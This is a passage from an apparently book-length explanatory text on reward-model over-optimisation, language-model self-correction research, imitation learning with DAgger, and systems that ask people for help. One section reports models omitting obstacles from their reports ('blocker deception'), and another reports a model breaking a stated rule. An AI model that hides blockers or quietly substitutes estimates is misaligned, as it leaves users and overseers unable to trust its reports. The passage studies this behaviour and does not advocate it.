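One safeguard is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-$n$ sampling, true quality didn't fall with either of the last two, more cautious rules, but the plain average failed when 25% of the preference labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but prevented it completely only when combined with a small KL penalty. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) got similar results with fewer computing resources by using a single network with three output layers.

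As with classifiers, ensembles don't help with errors that all their members share. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles of reward models worked better when the members had different pretraining seeds than when only their fine-tuning seeds differed. Both kinds beat a single model, but even the more varied ensemble left some exploitable errors because every member made them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, the trained system approaches the one that optimizing for true quality would produce, but if the members share a bias, it approaches one that optimizes for the bias.

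Disagreement between reward models may not be a good guide to which answers people should compare next. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons by ensemble uncertainty did no better than choosing them at random.

The remaining option is to collect more comparisons, and its returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper bound on the average gain in true quality:

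$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality among possible answers, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A developer should therefore let $K$ grow roughly as $\log(pM)$, because a smaller $K$ leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger $K$ risks over-optimisation. When the amount of data limits the gain, increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million raises the possible gain by only about 40%.

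The proof treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. Real reward models generalise to new answers, but the predicted formula still fitted well in experiments. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons supplied by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in true quality. It also held when the comparisons contained random mistakes, which change its constant but not its form. The experiments didn't test mistakes that human raters share, since the 70-billion-parameter model defined true quality.

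## Language models revising their own answers

A language model can reread its answer, look for mistakes and write a new version. The fourth premise of the argument against self-correction is that this review will repeat the same mistakes, because it relies on the same training. Most tests of this premise use questions with known answers, so that researchers can count how many answers a review corrects and how many it makes wrong.

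### What a second pass has to achieve

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a successful revision. The model was asked for the remainder when $(n+2)(n+4)(n+6)$ is divided by 7, given that $n$ leaves a remainder of 2. It correctly reduced the product to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192, but gave the remainder as 1. When told there might be an error, it replaced the 8 with its remainder, 1, and got 24 and then the right answer, 3.

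Revising an answer involves detecting that it is wrong, finding the mistake and fixing it. In *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) attributed poor self-correction to models' difficulty in finding mistakes, because the models could correct an error when given its location.

A model can also fix an error without detecting it, by solving the problem again and happening to get it right. But if it solved every problem again in the same way, it would on average lose as many right answers as it gained, so a review is useful only if it does better than a fresh attempt.

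Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $r$ the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and $d$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

$$(1-a)\,r - a\,d,$$

which is positive only if $d < r(1-a)/a$. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and its review fixes 30% of the errors, which is 30 answers. The review helps only if it spoils fewer than 30 of the 900 right answers, or 3.3%.

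| Right at first ($a$) | Break-even $d$ if $r$ = 30% |
|---|---|
| 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 3.3% |
| 99% | 0.3% |

The same review can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one. If it fixes 30% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, a model that starts at 60% accuracy rises to 69%, but one that starts at 90% falls to 88.5%.

### Reviews that lowered accuracy

Early papers reported large gains from asking models to review their own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated several of these experiments in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked a model to answer a question, look for problems in its answer, and then answer again. The tests included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

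| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Reviews stop once the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The last column follows the method of some earlier papers, which used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. A correct answer is therefore never changed to a wrong one, so $d$ is zero and accuracy cannot fall. Under this rule, a program that started at 75.8% on CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question, and picked at random among the options it hadn't yet tried would reach 87.9% after two rounds, almost as high as GPT-3.5.

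Without access to the correct answers, the models were poor at judging when to change their own. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and its changes more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. Huang and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell more on CommonSenseQA because its wrong options often look relevant, so a request to find problems can push a model towards one of them. They tried three wordings of the request on two other models, and none raised accuracy. Most of these tests used samples of 200 questions, so some of the smaller drops could be due to chance.

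Some earlier gains from self-correction had come from poor initial instructions. In one test, a model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, and a review for missing concepts raised coverage from 44% to 67%. But the original prompt hadn't clearly asked for every concept. With a clearer prompt, the first attempt covered 81.8%, and a review lowered this to 75.1%.

Reviews also take extra computation, which a developer could use for majority voting instead, where the model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with a single answer and 88.2% with a vote among nine. A debate between copies of the model, which also used nine responses, scored 83.0%. However, voting can't correct an error that most of the samples share, and semantic entropy can't reveal one.

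### Where the feedback comes from

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the conflicting results on self-correction and found the same flaws in many papers. Some papers used correct answers that a real user wouldn't have. Others started from weak prompts, or let the model use a search engine for the revision but not for the first answer. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study had shown models improving their best first answers on general tasks just by prompting themselves for feedback.

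Models could usually improve an answer when they received reliable feedback, such as the output of a program they had written. They had difficulty generating such feedback themselves. Training models specifically to revise their answers also worked, but many studies of this approach used more than 100,000 examples of feedback from people or stronger models.

Kamoi and colleagues found exceptions in tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model that has listed politicians born in New York can check each name by answering a separate question about where that person was born. This requires no outside information, because the separate questions may bring out knowledge that the model didn't use when it wrote the list.

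Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported more favourable results in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, which introduced CorrectBench, a benchmark for comparing 11 revision methods. One of them, Chain-of-Verification (CoVe), has the model write and answer its own checking questions. It raised average accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 18.6% to 37.4%. But GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, and the lower first score suggests a problem with the initial prompts or the answer format. The source of feedback mattered here too, as the Reflexion method lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 18.8 points without external tools and raised it by 3.4 points with them.

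Tie and colleagues also measured $r$ and $d$ by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet apply CoVe to right and wrong answers from different models. On GPQA, Claude corrected 32% of the wrong answers and made 8% of the right ones wrong. On HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, the figures were 52% and 7%. Claude's own first answers were right 32% of the time on GPQA and 88% on HotpotQA. At those accuracies, the formula gives a gain of 19 points on GPQA but only 0.2 points on HotpotQA, even though Claude corrected a larger share of the wrong answers on HotpotQA.

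### The same error in someone else's message

A model may leave an error alone because it doesn't know better or because nothing prompts it to use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by planting the same error in two places. In one version, the model's reply to "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" already began with "The answer is 3", and the model continued from there. In the other, the wrong answer was part of the user's message. The tests ranged from trivial questions like this to mathematical solutions of many steps. Tsui defines the blind spot as

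$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's own text}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}.$$

The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's accuracy when the error it must correct is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% of the time when it is its own has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. These results fit Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own.

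Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer in 4.5% of cases without the word and 79.3% with it, compared with 89.4% in reasoning mode. The models were evidently capable of correcting these errors. But every answer in the test contained an error, so the experiment did not measure how often adding "Wait" would spoil a right answer.

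Tsui traces the blind spot to human labels. People who write demonstrations usually supply a finished answer, and raters prefer polished ones, so the training data rarely show a writer making a mistake and then fixing it. In five common training datasets, the typical answer contained none of the words, such as "wait" or "hold on", that often introduce a correction. The typical answer in one dataset written by reasoning models contained 170 of them.

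Changing a model's internal activations can have a similar effect to adding "Wait". In two small models, Tsui found a direction in activation space that distinguished an error in the model's own text from the same error in the user's message. Shifting the activations along this direction, towards their values for errors in the user's message, made the models correct more of their own errors. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in that direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

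Real mistakes were much harder to catch than planted ones. When Tsui put errors that models had made themselves in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the rest, as the fourth premise would predict. Having a model recheck its answer can therefore fix some errors, but probably a much smaller share than the results on planted errors suggest.

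### Whether stronger models correct themselves better

A better model may fix more of its errors, but the errors it makes may also be harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three models the same 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and tested separately how well each model detected and corrected its wrong answers.

| Model | First answers right | Errors detected | Errors fixed |
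|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.0% | 17 of 30 (57%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 137 of 168 (82%) | 45 of 168 (27%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 15 of 148 (10%) | 43 of 148 (29%) |

DeepSeek, the most accurate model, fixed the smallest share of its errors. Li proposes that strong models make fewer but deeper mistakes. By the models' own classification, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation errors, while 77% of DeepSeek's were errors of logic or misreadings of the problem. But DeepSeek made only 30 errors, and the 95% confidence interval for the share it fixed is 6% to 35%, which overlaps widely with the other models' intervals. The result gives reason to doubt that self-correction improves automatically with accuracy, but it isn't good evidence that self-correction gets worse.

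Claude 3 Haiku fixed almost three times as many errors as it detected, so it must have fixed many by solving the problem again. GPT-3.5's high detection rate is also hard to interpret, because Li tested only wrong answers, and a model that called every answer wrong would detect all its errors. Li also asked the models to locate each mistake and then gave them that location as a hint. With the hint, GPT-3.5 fixed 15% of its errors, down from 27%, and Claude 3 Haiku fixed 13%, down from 29%. DeepSeek fixed 8 errors, up from 5. Tyen and colleagues had found that knowing the location helps, but a wrong location can direct the model to a step that was correct.

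Li didn't measure how often reviews changed right answers to wrong ones. At the accuracies and correction rates in the table, a review would lower GPT-3.5's accuracy if it did this to more than 13.6% of the model's right answers. For DeepSeek, the threshold is only 1.1%.

### Answers that are easy to check

Newer models sometimes gain a great deal from review. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models without tools or outside feedback. The largest gains were on satisfiability problems, which ask for a combination of true and false values that makes a logical formula true. For example, the formula

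$$(A \lor B) \land (\lnot A \lor C) \land (\lnot B \lor \lnot C)$$

is true if $A$ and $C$ are true and $B$ is false. Finding such a combination can take a long search when there are many variables, but checking one only requires substituting the values into each bracket.

Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on these problems rose from 75.6% to 93.6% after a review. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of reasoning tasks, went from 35.0% to 34.5%. The shares of answers that the review corrected and made wrong, calculated from the paper's figures, explain the difference.

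| Claude Haiku 4.5 on | Before review | After review | Wrong answers fixed ($r$) | Right answers spoiled ($d$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| BBEH, open-ended | 28.8% | 31.9% | 14% | 24% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |

On satisfiability problems, the model fixed most of its errors and changed no right answers to wrong ones, because it could check each answer against the formula. It also gained slightly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but for a different reason. It changed over three-quarters of its right answers to wrong ones, yet so few answers were right to begin with that almost any change was likely to help or make no difference.

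The other four models also improved on satisfiability problems. Mistral Large went from 34.6% to 65.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro went from 97% to 100%. On the multiple-choice BBEH questions, two of the five models improved significantly, by 4 to 6 points. Within BBEH, reviews tended to help more on tasks that two language models had rated as easy to check (a rank correlation of 0.65).

Some tasks, such as the word game Codenames, have no clear right answer to check against. A player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its clues, it changed them in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved slightly, so the problem may be specific to this model and prompt.

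These results contradict the broad claim that language models can't correct themselves without outside feedback, and they support Kamoi and colleagues' explanation of when self-correction works. But Stav and colleagues didn't compare the reviews with majority voting, so their experiments don't show that a review is the best use of the extra computation.

### Training a model to revise

Developers can train a model to revise its answers instead of only asking it to. Kumar and colleagues first trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to imitate its own successful revisions. They collected pairs of its attempts at MATH, a set of competition problems, and trained it on the pairs in which a wrong answer was followed by a right one. Before this training, reviewing its answers lowered the model's accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%. After it, reviewing still lowered accuracy, from 55.4% to 41.2%. A variant that paired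 each wrong answer with a separately written right one did better, but reviewing raised accuracy by only 1.8 points. When the researchers added examples of right answers that stayed right, reviewing no longer fixed or spoiled any answers.

Training the model to imitate example corrections failed partly because the training created a distribution shift. The examples contained the original model's mistakes, but the trained model made different ones. As training went on, the model got better at correcting the original mistakes and worse at correcting its own.

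The model could also do well on the training problems without learning to revise, by giving the best possible answer at the first attempt and leaving it unchanged. As with the sofas and the grass, two rules fitted the training data equally well, and the model tended to learn the one that wouldn't help on new problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts led to the same result, even though it trained the model on its own mistakes.

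Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning in two stages. The first stage rewards a right second attempt while a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The model therefore keeps making mistakes that it can practise on. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement, so the reward for the second attempt is

$$R_2 + \alpha\,(R_2 - R_1),$$

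where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\alpha = 2$, fixing a wrong answer earns 3 points, keeping a right answer earns 1, failing to fix a wrong answer earns 0, and spoiling a right answer costs 2.

A model trained with SCoRe solved 60.0% of the MATH problems at its first attempt and 64.4% at its second. Before training, it corrected 10% of its wrong answers when revising and made 30% of its right ones wrong. After training, these figures were 14.5% and 2.3%, so most of the improvement came from keeping right answers. The same model trained only to get its first attempt right reached 61.8%, so learning to revise added a net 2.6 points.

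SCoRe's training rewards all depended on comparing an answer with the correct one or running a program's tests. The trained model can revise its answers without either check, so SCoRe needs outside information during training rather than during use. This works only if what the model learns in training carries over to use.

### Reconsideration in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their working at length before answering, often with remarks such as "Wait" or "let me check that". Developers train them largely by reinforcement on problems with checkable answers. Rewarding the final answer doesn't penalise a mistake that the model later fixes, whereas training on error-free demonstrations does. Tsui found little or no blind spot in these models.

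*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models recover from errors by changing something near the start of a model's solution, such as a decimal point or a key phrase, and letting the model continue. On GSM8K, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 fell from 96.4% to 89.3%, while Llama 3.3 70B, which isn't a reasoning model, fell from 96.4% to 43.1%. Even so, Llama often recovered without being asked to check its work. Like Tsui's errors, though, these were planted and may have been easier to spot than natural ones.

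Studies of natural reasoning have found much smaller benefits. *First Try Matters* (2025) splits a model's reasoning where it first states a possible answer. The text after that point made up 17% to 48% of the total but added only 1.4% to 3.5% to accuracy. The paper calls a later passage corrective if it changes a wrong answer to a right one, and confirmatory if it leaves the answer unchanged. The models reconsidered more on easy problems than on difficult ones. However, the method doesn't count mistakes that a model fixes before it first states an answer.

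*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examines reflections that merely affirm the preceding reasoning, including checks that a model starts after it has already given the right answer. The models tended to be less confident about the first word of these reflections than about that of other reflections. Developers could use this difference to find and remove checks that are probably unnecessary.

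*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined more than a million reasoning traces from several models and stages of training. The models rarely changed approach partway through their reasoning, and training didn't make these changes more common. The changes seldom improved accuracy. But when the researchers made models reconsider at points where their uncertainty was high, accuracy reliably rose.

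The break-even formula suggests why it matters which answers a model reviews. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and its review fixes 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones. Reviewing everything fixes 30 answers and spoils 90. If the model is unsure about 200 of its answers, of which 120 are right and 80 are wrong, reviewing only these fixes 24 and spoils 12. The review works at the same rates, but a larger share of the answers it covers are wrong. This approach requires a usable measure of uncertainty, which the model may not have on unfamiliar data.

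### Revision on unfamiliar tasks

Most of these experiments used school mathematics and other familiar types of problem, so they provide little evidence about errors outside the training distribution. A few tested whether the ability to revise carries over to new problems, but these were usually fairly similar to the familiar ones.

Kumar and colleagues also used SCoRe to train a second model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, on one set of short programming exercises, and tested it on another, HumanEval. The model's accuracy rose from 52.4% at the first attempt to 64.6% at the second, while without this training it rose from 53.7% to 56.7%. A model trained by imitation got worse, falling from 56.1% to 54.3%, yet it was almost as good as the SCoRe model at repairing a fixed set of wrong programs written by another model. A model can therefore do well at correcting prepared mistakes and still be poor at correcting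 its own.

Tsui tested a larger shift in subject between training and testing by training a small model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that contained corrections. Over 98% of the examples were unrelated to mathematics, but the training reduced the blind spot on mathematical problems by 76%. The habit of correcting errors evidently carried over to mathematics. However, the model had already learned mathematics, so the result doesn't show that the habit would help where it lacks the relevant knowledge.

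A change of style alone can disrupt self-correction. In Silver and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning model QwQ solved 66.4% of the GSM8K problems when the altered opening came from its own solution, but only 24.0% when it came from another model's. QwQ's self-checking seemed to depend on the style of the text it was continuing. R1 solved 89.3% and 87.0%, so not all reasoning models are this sensitive to style.

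*Illusions of reflection* (2025) gave models the more open-ended task of writing new puzzles for the cognitive reflection test, a set of questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. The rules forbade copying existing puzzles. Every model did better after reflecting on its first attempt, but the same category of error recurred in 85% of 567 attempts at reflection. Reasoning models gained no more than the others. One reasoning model, o4-mini, mentioned the rule against copying in its reasoning and then chose a forbidden puzzle. Asking the models simply to try again worked about as well as some of the prompts that guided their reflection, which suggests that part of the gain came from having a second attempt.

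### Noticing a problem without reporting it

Counts of the wrong answers a model fixes and the right answers it spoils don't measure what it tells its user. An agent that can't complete a task may have noticed exactly what went wrong, but the user won't know unless the agent reports it.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that, in two tests, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". On most other alignment tests, the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra.

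OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. An instruction to report obstacles doesn't tell the agent which file is missing, so in many of these cases the agent must already have had the information. Developers can fix such failures by changing what they ask for and reward, but better error detection would make little difference. The earlier finding that agents often notice a reason to stop and then carry on also supports this conclusion.

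An unreported problem can harm the user as much as an undetected one. If an agent can't find last month's sales file and uses estimates instead, it can't recover the real figures by rereading its report. The user may have the file, but has no reason to look for it unless the agent says it was missing.

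## Asking a person for help

An agent that reports a missing file gives its user the chance to supply it. Developers design many systems to do the routine work and ask a person for help with the rest. With a robot or a car, the person has to help during the task, because each action changes the next situation.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a developer trains a car to steer by imitating a skilled driver. Nearly all the recordings show the car in the middle of its lane, because a skilled driver keeps it there. The trained system drifts slightly to the right, where the road looks different from most of the recordings, and it steers a little worse. It then drifts further, until the road looks unlike any of the recordings. The training distribution consists of situations that the driver's steering led to, and the system's own steering has taken it outside them. The system can therefore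 cause a distribution shift by itself, even on the same road and in the same weather.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Take a task of $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and a system that disagrees with the demonstrator in a share $\varepsilon$ of the situations the demonstrator visits. The system's total cost can exceed the demonstrator's by at most

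$$T^2 \varepsilon.$$

For 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, so the system could get every step wrong. This can happen if the car is certain to make a mistake on the first step, which averages out to a 1% error rate over 100 steps, and that mistake takes it off the road for good. If the errors are spread evenly and the car never recovers from its first one, it averages about 37 bad steps. A classifier with the same error rate would get about 1 photograph in 100 wrong, because its answer to one photograph doesn't affect the next.

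The bound grows with the square of the task's length, so a task twice as long can cost four times as much.

### Labels for the system's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works in rounds, collecting labels in the situations that the system's own actions lead to.

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the developer trains a first system on the recordings.
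2. The system performs the task, mistakes included.
3. The demonstrator labels each situation the system reached with the action they would have taken there.
4. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier ones, trains a new system on the whole collection, and goes back to step 2.

At the end, the developer keeps the version that performs best in a separate test.

The bound for DAgger depends on how easily the demonstrator could recover from a mistake. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one version of the system has an extra cost of at most

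$$u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + \text{a constant},$$

where $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any single system of the chosen type could achieve on all the situations collected. With 100 steps, a 1% error rate and $u = 1$, the first term is 1 instead of 100. If a mistake costs up to five steps to put right, it is 5. If a mistake can ruin the rest of the task, $u$ can be as high as 100, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than plain imitation's.

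Plain imitation's 1% error rate is also measured in situations the demonstrator encountered, while DAgger's is measured in those that successive versions of the system reached, which may be harder to get right. The proof assumes unlimited practice runs in each round and a strongly convex loss, roughly a bowl-shaped one with a single lowest point. Neural networks don't generally have such a loss.

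Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the track floats in space and a kart can fall off the edge. A simple controller learned to steer from the game's images and a person's joystick movements. With plain imitation, extra demonstration laps didn't help, because they were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never fell off after 15. Each round used one lap, or about 1,000 labels. At five labels a second, 15 laps come to about 50 minutes of driving.

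In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the system that imitated it never learned what to do when it was right next to one, and often got stuck there. DAgger supplied examples of that situation. The benefit was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the system's earlier answers affect only a small part of its next input. DAgger raised accuracy on individual letters from 83.6% to 85.5%.

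People find it awkward to label actions while someone or something else is driving. Later methods for robots, such as HG-DAgger from 2018, instead let the person watch and take over when the robot is about to fail, and the robot learns from these takeovers. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence trained a model called π*0.6 by combining such human corrections with reinforcement learning from the robot's own attempts.

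### Letting the system decide when to ask

Plaut argues that the system itself should ask for supervision. Constant supervision becomes impractical as the number of systems grows, and people may react too slowly to check every action. If systems ask only when they need to, one supervisor could serve many of them. Plaut's example is a robot that learned to make coffee on a clear worktop and now finds a vase there. The robot can't tell from its training data whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral, but it could find out by asking a single question.

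Learning to defer goes beyond selective classification by also taking into account how well the person would do. The system hands over a case $x$ when

$$p_{\text{person}}(x) - c > p_{\text{model}}(x),$$

where the two probabilities are those of a right answer and $c$ is the cost of taking up the person's time.

| X-ray | Model right | Radiologist right | Difference | Decision if $c$ = 5 points |
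|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred image | 60% | 55% | −5 points | Keep |
| Sharp image, rare disease | 85% | 98% | +13 points | Hand over |

A rule based only on the model's confidence would refer the blurred image first, although the radiologist is no better than the model at reading it. To learn when the radiologist is more likely to be right, the system needs training examples that include both the correct answer and the radiologist's. Because this rule is also learned from data, it can fail under distribution shift. If the pet classifier is 99% confident that a dog on a sofa is a cat, it won't refer the image to the owner, even if the owner could answer reliably.

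Language models can hand back some risky tasks without special training. Plaut describes an experiment by Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) in which 12 models worked as agents on 144 tasks, and another language model scored their safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Telling the agents that they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. Listing the situations in which they must quit, such as when they couldn't rule out harmful consequences, raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The experiment didn't test a prompt that mentioned safety but not quitting, so the reminder to be careful may explain part of the gain.

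### Mistakes that nobody can undo

DAgger lets the system make mistakes and labels them afterwards, which is too late if a mistake is irreversible. Without help, a learner can't be sure of avoiding an irreversible mistake even on its first choice. Suppose it faces two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to none. It can't tell them apart without trying one, and it can't undo that choice.

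Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give the learner a mentor. At each step it can either act or ask, and if it asks, the mentor shows what they would do in that situation. Let $\mu_t$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through the whole run is the product

$$\mu_1 \times \mu_2 \times \dots \times \mu_T.$$

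If each step is 99.9% safe, the chance of getting through 2,000 steps safely is only 14%. A low average risk is not enough, so the researchers require the learner's total risk to approach the mentor's.

They assume that advice carries over to similar situations, which they call local generalisation. Let $\pi^m(x)$ be the mentor's action in situation $x$. If the learner is in $x$ but uses the mentor's action from another situation $x'$, the effect on safety is limited by the distance between the two:

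$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a similar 3.1 mm spot. The constant $L$ sets how quickly advice loses its value as the distance between cases grows.

Even with this assumption, the first result is negative. If a learner's rate of asking falls towards zero, then in the worst case its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 1 as the run gets longer, even if its mentor would never cause one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions and chooses the right action for each independently, so advice about one region doesn't help in another. A learner that seldom asks gets no advice in most regions and has to guess. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but there are enough of them to make catastrophe nearly certain.

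The result becomes positive if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family simple enough for a limited number of answers to narrow it down. (The usual technical condition is a finite VC dimension and a limit on how concentrated the situations can be.) The learner maintains a set of candidate policies and uses them to propose an action. It then finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the learner asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the action. It also asks at random now and then to find out which candidates match the mentor.

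As the run gets longer, the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to a learner that must also earn reward, where actions have permanent effects and the learner is never reset to the start. This learner's average reward per step approaches the mentor's.

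The share of steps on which the system asks a question falls roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The table illustrates this rate with all the other factors in the formula set to 1.

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, 10,000 steps | The same, 100 million steps | Increase in length that halves the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 16 times |
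| 2 | 22% | 4.6% | 64 times |
| 10 | 66% | 43% | About 4 million times |

These are upper bounds for the worst case, and a real learner might ask for help much less often. But a traffic scene takes far more than ten numbers to describe, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a car would become self-sufficient in a practical length of time. Plaut and colleagues say their bounds are "only barely sublinear" in high dimensions. They expect that starting from an existing dataset, instead of from nothing, could improve the bounds a lot.

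The guarantee also requires the learner to measure exactly how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect OOD detector, which Fang and colleagues proved is impossible in general. The learner also becomes only about as safe as its mentor.

A learner with no mentor can still be cautious if it has a safe fallback. Plaut describes a 2026 result with Liaw in which an agent chooses at each step between its trained policy and a fallback that is known to be safe but earns no reward. The agent tries its policy in situations close to familiar ones, gradually moves to less familiar ones, and stops using the policy wherever it performs badly. If reward changes smoothly with distance and situations arrive independently from one distribution, the agent's average loss compared with the best possible choices goes to zero. The result depends on the fallback being safe.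 Stopping is safe for a coffee robot, but a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger.

### What the mentor has to provide

In these proofs, the mentor is always available and answers before the learner has to act. In practice, a request for help can come too late, as most of the CoinRun agent's requests did. A car travelling at 65 miles an hour covers about 870 metres in 30 seconds, so a warning 100 metres before a closed lane leaves no time for a person to look at the camera images and reply. The car has to slow down or stop based on its own uncertainty, before a person can confirm that there is a problem.

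The person also has to know the answer. A remote assistant who sees only what the cameras show may not be able to judge how deep a flood is. In the maze with the red line and the yellow gem, only the person who set the goal could have answered.

Finally, there must be enough people to answer the questions. Suppose a company runs 1,000 driverless cars, each car asks one question an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Answering them all keeps about 8 people busy. If the cars ask ten times as often, the company needs about 83. A staff of 10 could answer only 1,200 of the 10,000 questions that arrive in the first hour. The other 8,800 would still be waiting when the hour ended, and a car that asked then would wait more than seven hours if the staff answered questions in order.

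A company can plan for the average number of questions from its cars if they run into trouble independently. The plan fails when an event puts every car in the same unfamiliar situation at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis, and traffic lights went dark across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that this is the safest choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the power cut.

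The requests for confirmation came close together and formed a backlog. Some cars had to wait for a reply, which added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in waves.

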